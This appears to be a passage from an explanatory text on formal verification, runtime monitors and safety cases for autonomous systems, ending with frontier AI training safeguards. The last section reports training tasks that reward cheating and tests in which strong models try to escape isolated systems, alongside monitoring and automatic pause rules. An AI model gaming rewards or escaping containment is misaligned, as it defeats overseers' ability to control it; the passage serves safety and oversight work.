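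Even a crude simulation can be useful for this. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* cites a study of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests, in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one. But reproducing a known bug is easier than finding it, so the study does not show that simulation would have caught all 32 before the field tests.

Testing alone cannot establish the failure rates that aviation requires. For catastrophic failures, the limit is typically one in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of meeting it, testers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A proof avoids this problem for the logic of the ethical decision component, but not for the cameras and the planner, whose errors can cause the same accident.

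Formal proof already has a place in the certification of conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for airborne software, sets out how developers may use formal methods as evidence. The railway industry uses formal verification for its most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking. By 2020, driverless underground trains had run in Nuremberg for over a decade without an accident (Fisher et al., 2020). But most driverless trains make few decisions. They run on protected tracks, and a control centre or trackside equipment gives them permission to enter each section. At the time, it was unclear how anyone could approve a train that had to grant itself that permission.

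Verified ethical components are further from approval than these trains. Webster's aircraft, Ethan's planners and the ethical NAO robots were all part of research demonstrations. The aircraft was virtual, the planners were stand-ins, and the robots worked in an arena smaller than most living rooms. Fisher and colleagues discussed autonomous systems in seven domains, from vacuum cleaners to self-driving cars, and acknowledged that such systems were "not likely to be certified" at that time.

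### Staying within the certified limits

A certificate depends on the conditions at the time of certification, but both the system and its surroundings change. Owners could have a robot reassessed after every change, but many changes don't affect safety. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that the system should check whether it is still within its certified limits and, if it is about to leave them, act to stop the problem getting worse. They call this self-certification, although the system does not issue itself a new certificate, and regulators normally use the term for a manufacturer's declaration that its own product complies.

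The agent uses several models for this, including a safety model and a self model. Engineers derive the safety model from the safety case, and it describes the certified limits. The self model describes the system's parts and what each can currently do. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10, the agent can infer a fault and rely on other sensors.

In the team's main example, an unmanned aircraft must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second:

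□◇≤1 send(flight status, user)

The self model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive:

working(antenna) ↔ send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user)

When the antenna is damaged, the agent forms the belief that the antenna is not working. A monitor then reports a violation, on the assumption that the aircraft cannot send. But the antenna is defined as not working if the aircraft has lost the ability to send or to receive, so the aircraft may still be able to send. Fisher, Collins and colleagues deal with this in the next step, where the agent assesses the damage and may find that it can still send. If it cannot, it looks for another way to continue safely, and in the worst case makes an emergency landing. Engineers could prevent the false alarm by giving sending and receiving separate entries in the self model.

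The team expected to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents and a program cannot easily extract requirements from them. In the low-fuel case, a monitor could check some of the limits by confirming that it is daytime, that the aircraft is over the surveyed region and that the program has the right hash. It could not check for harms missing from the policy, because the safety case does not describe them.

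This weakness also affects ordinary certification. Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out that current methods often assume a finite set of hazards that can be identified beforehand and do not change during the system's life. A delivery robot that learns a new shortcut can encounter a hazard that no one analysed, without crossing any monitored limit.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover the effects of an AI system on the world, and not only the choices of one component. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Such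 a guarantee could take the form

P(the system satisfies φ in world model M) ≥ 1 − ε

where φ is the specification and ε is the largest acceptable chance of failure.

The shield for the hot water tank is a small example. Its world model gives the range of possible flows, its specification forbids overflowing and running dry, and an algorithm determines which actions keep the tank safe. The guarantee is about the water in the tank, whereas Ethan's proof takes the label on each landing site as given. A comparable guarantee for the aircraft would need a world model that predicts who is in the field and what the landing would do to them, so that the verifier would also prove that the labels are accurate.

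Proof is most attractive for systems so capable that testing them is not convincing. A learning system may search out the rare situation that testers missed, as the delivery robot did, and some disasters are unacceptable even once. A proof covers every situation the world model allows, including those nobody thought to test.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the physical world and human harm are hard to model in this way. A proof concerns the symbols in a model, and its value depends on how well those symbols match reality. One number describes the level of a water tank well enough. No similar description of a human body would let a verifier prove that a new drug will harm nobody, so people still run clinical trials. Harm is also hard to define, as the attempts to encode ethical rules for a single house have shown.

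A supporter can reply that the world model only has to allow everything that might happen, not predict it exactly. The tank's model, for example, includes every flow the pump can produce. A specification can likewise replace harm with something easier to measure. Webster and colleagues proved that their aircraft stays 500 feet from an intruder in their model of the airspace, because they could not define every way for an aircraft to hurt someone.

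Proving that a system satisfies a cautious stand-in for harm works when the system can still do its job. An aircraft can stay 500 feet from other aircraft and still reach its destination. A surgical robot has to touch the patient, and a model that allowed for every possible reaction of the body would rule out every operation. For an assistant that advises millions of people, it is hard to say what the stand-in would be.

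Software is a more promising subject for proof, because programming languages can be defined exactly. Proof-carrying code already guarantees that a program reads only the permitted parts of memory. That proof does not cover what people do with the program's output, so Dickson's point about human harm still applies.

Adding probabilities helps with known uncertainties, such as wind or sensor noise, but not with causes that the world model leaves out. If a cause is missing, ε can be small in the model while the real risk may be large, which is the vocabulary coverage problem on a larger scale. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a general guarantee that an AI system will not harm people, but much weaker against guarantees for narrow tasks with measurable limits. Verifying a component provides a weaker guarantee than either, but its assumptions are few enough to list in a safety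 case.

### Safety cases for training frontier models

AI companies have begun to use the language of safety cases for their most capable ("frontier") models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called a safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

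The proposed evidence comes from three kinds of safeguard: alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own isolated test environments to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment.

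*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes how people would review the safety case for a training run. Someone outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected runs immediately.

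OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. It also described training frontier models without live internet access and having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. These attempts are a demanding test of containment, but a failed escape shows only that those models did not find a way out in the time they had.

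Formal proof is not among the safeguards in either press account. It could still support a few of the smaller claims. One of the guidelines requires a run to pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. With a deadline of t minutes, the requirement is

□(alert ∧ no response for t minutes → run paused)

The program that enforces this rule could be small, explicit and separate from the model in training, so a model checker could search all its states. OpenAI would still need other evidence that the monitor raises an alert when a model misbehaves, and that the pause command reaches every computer in the run.
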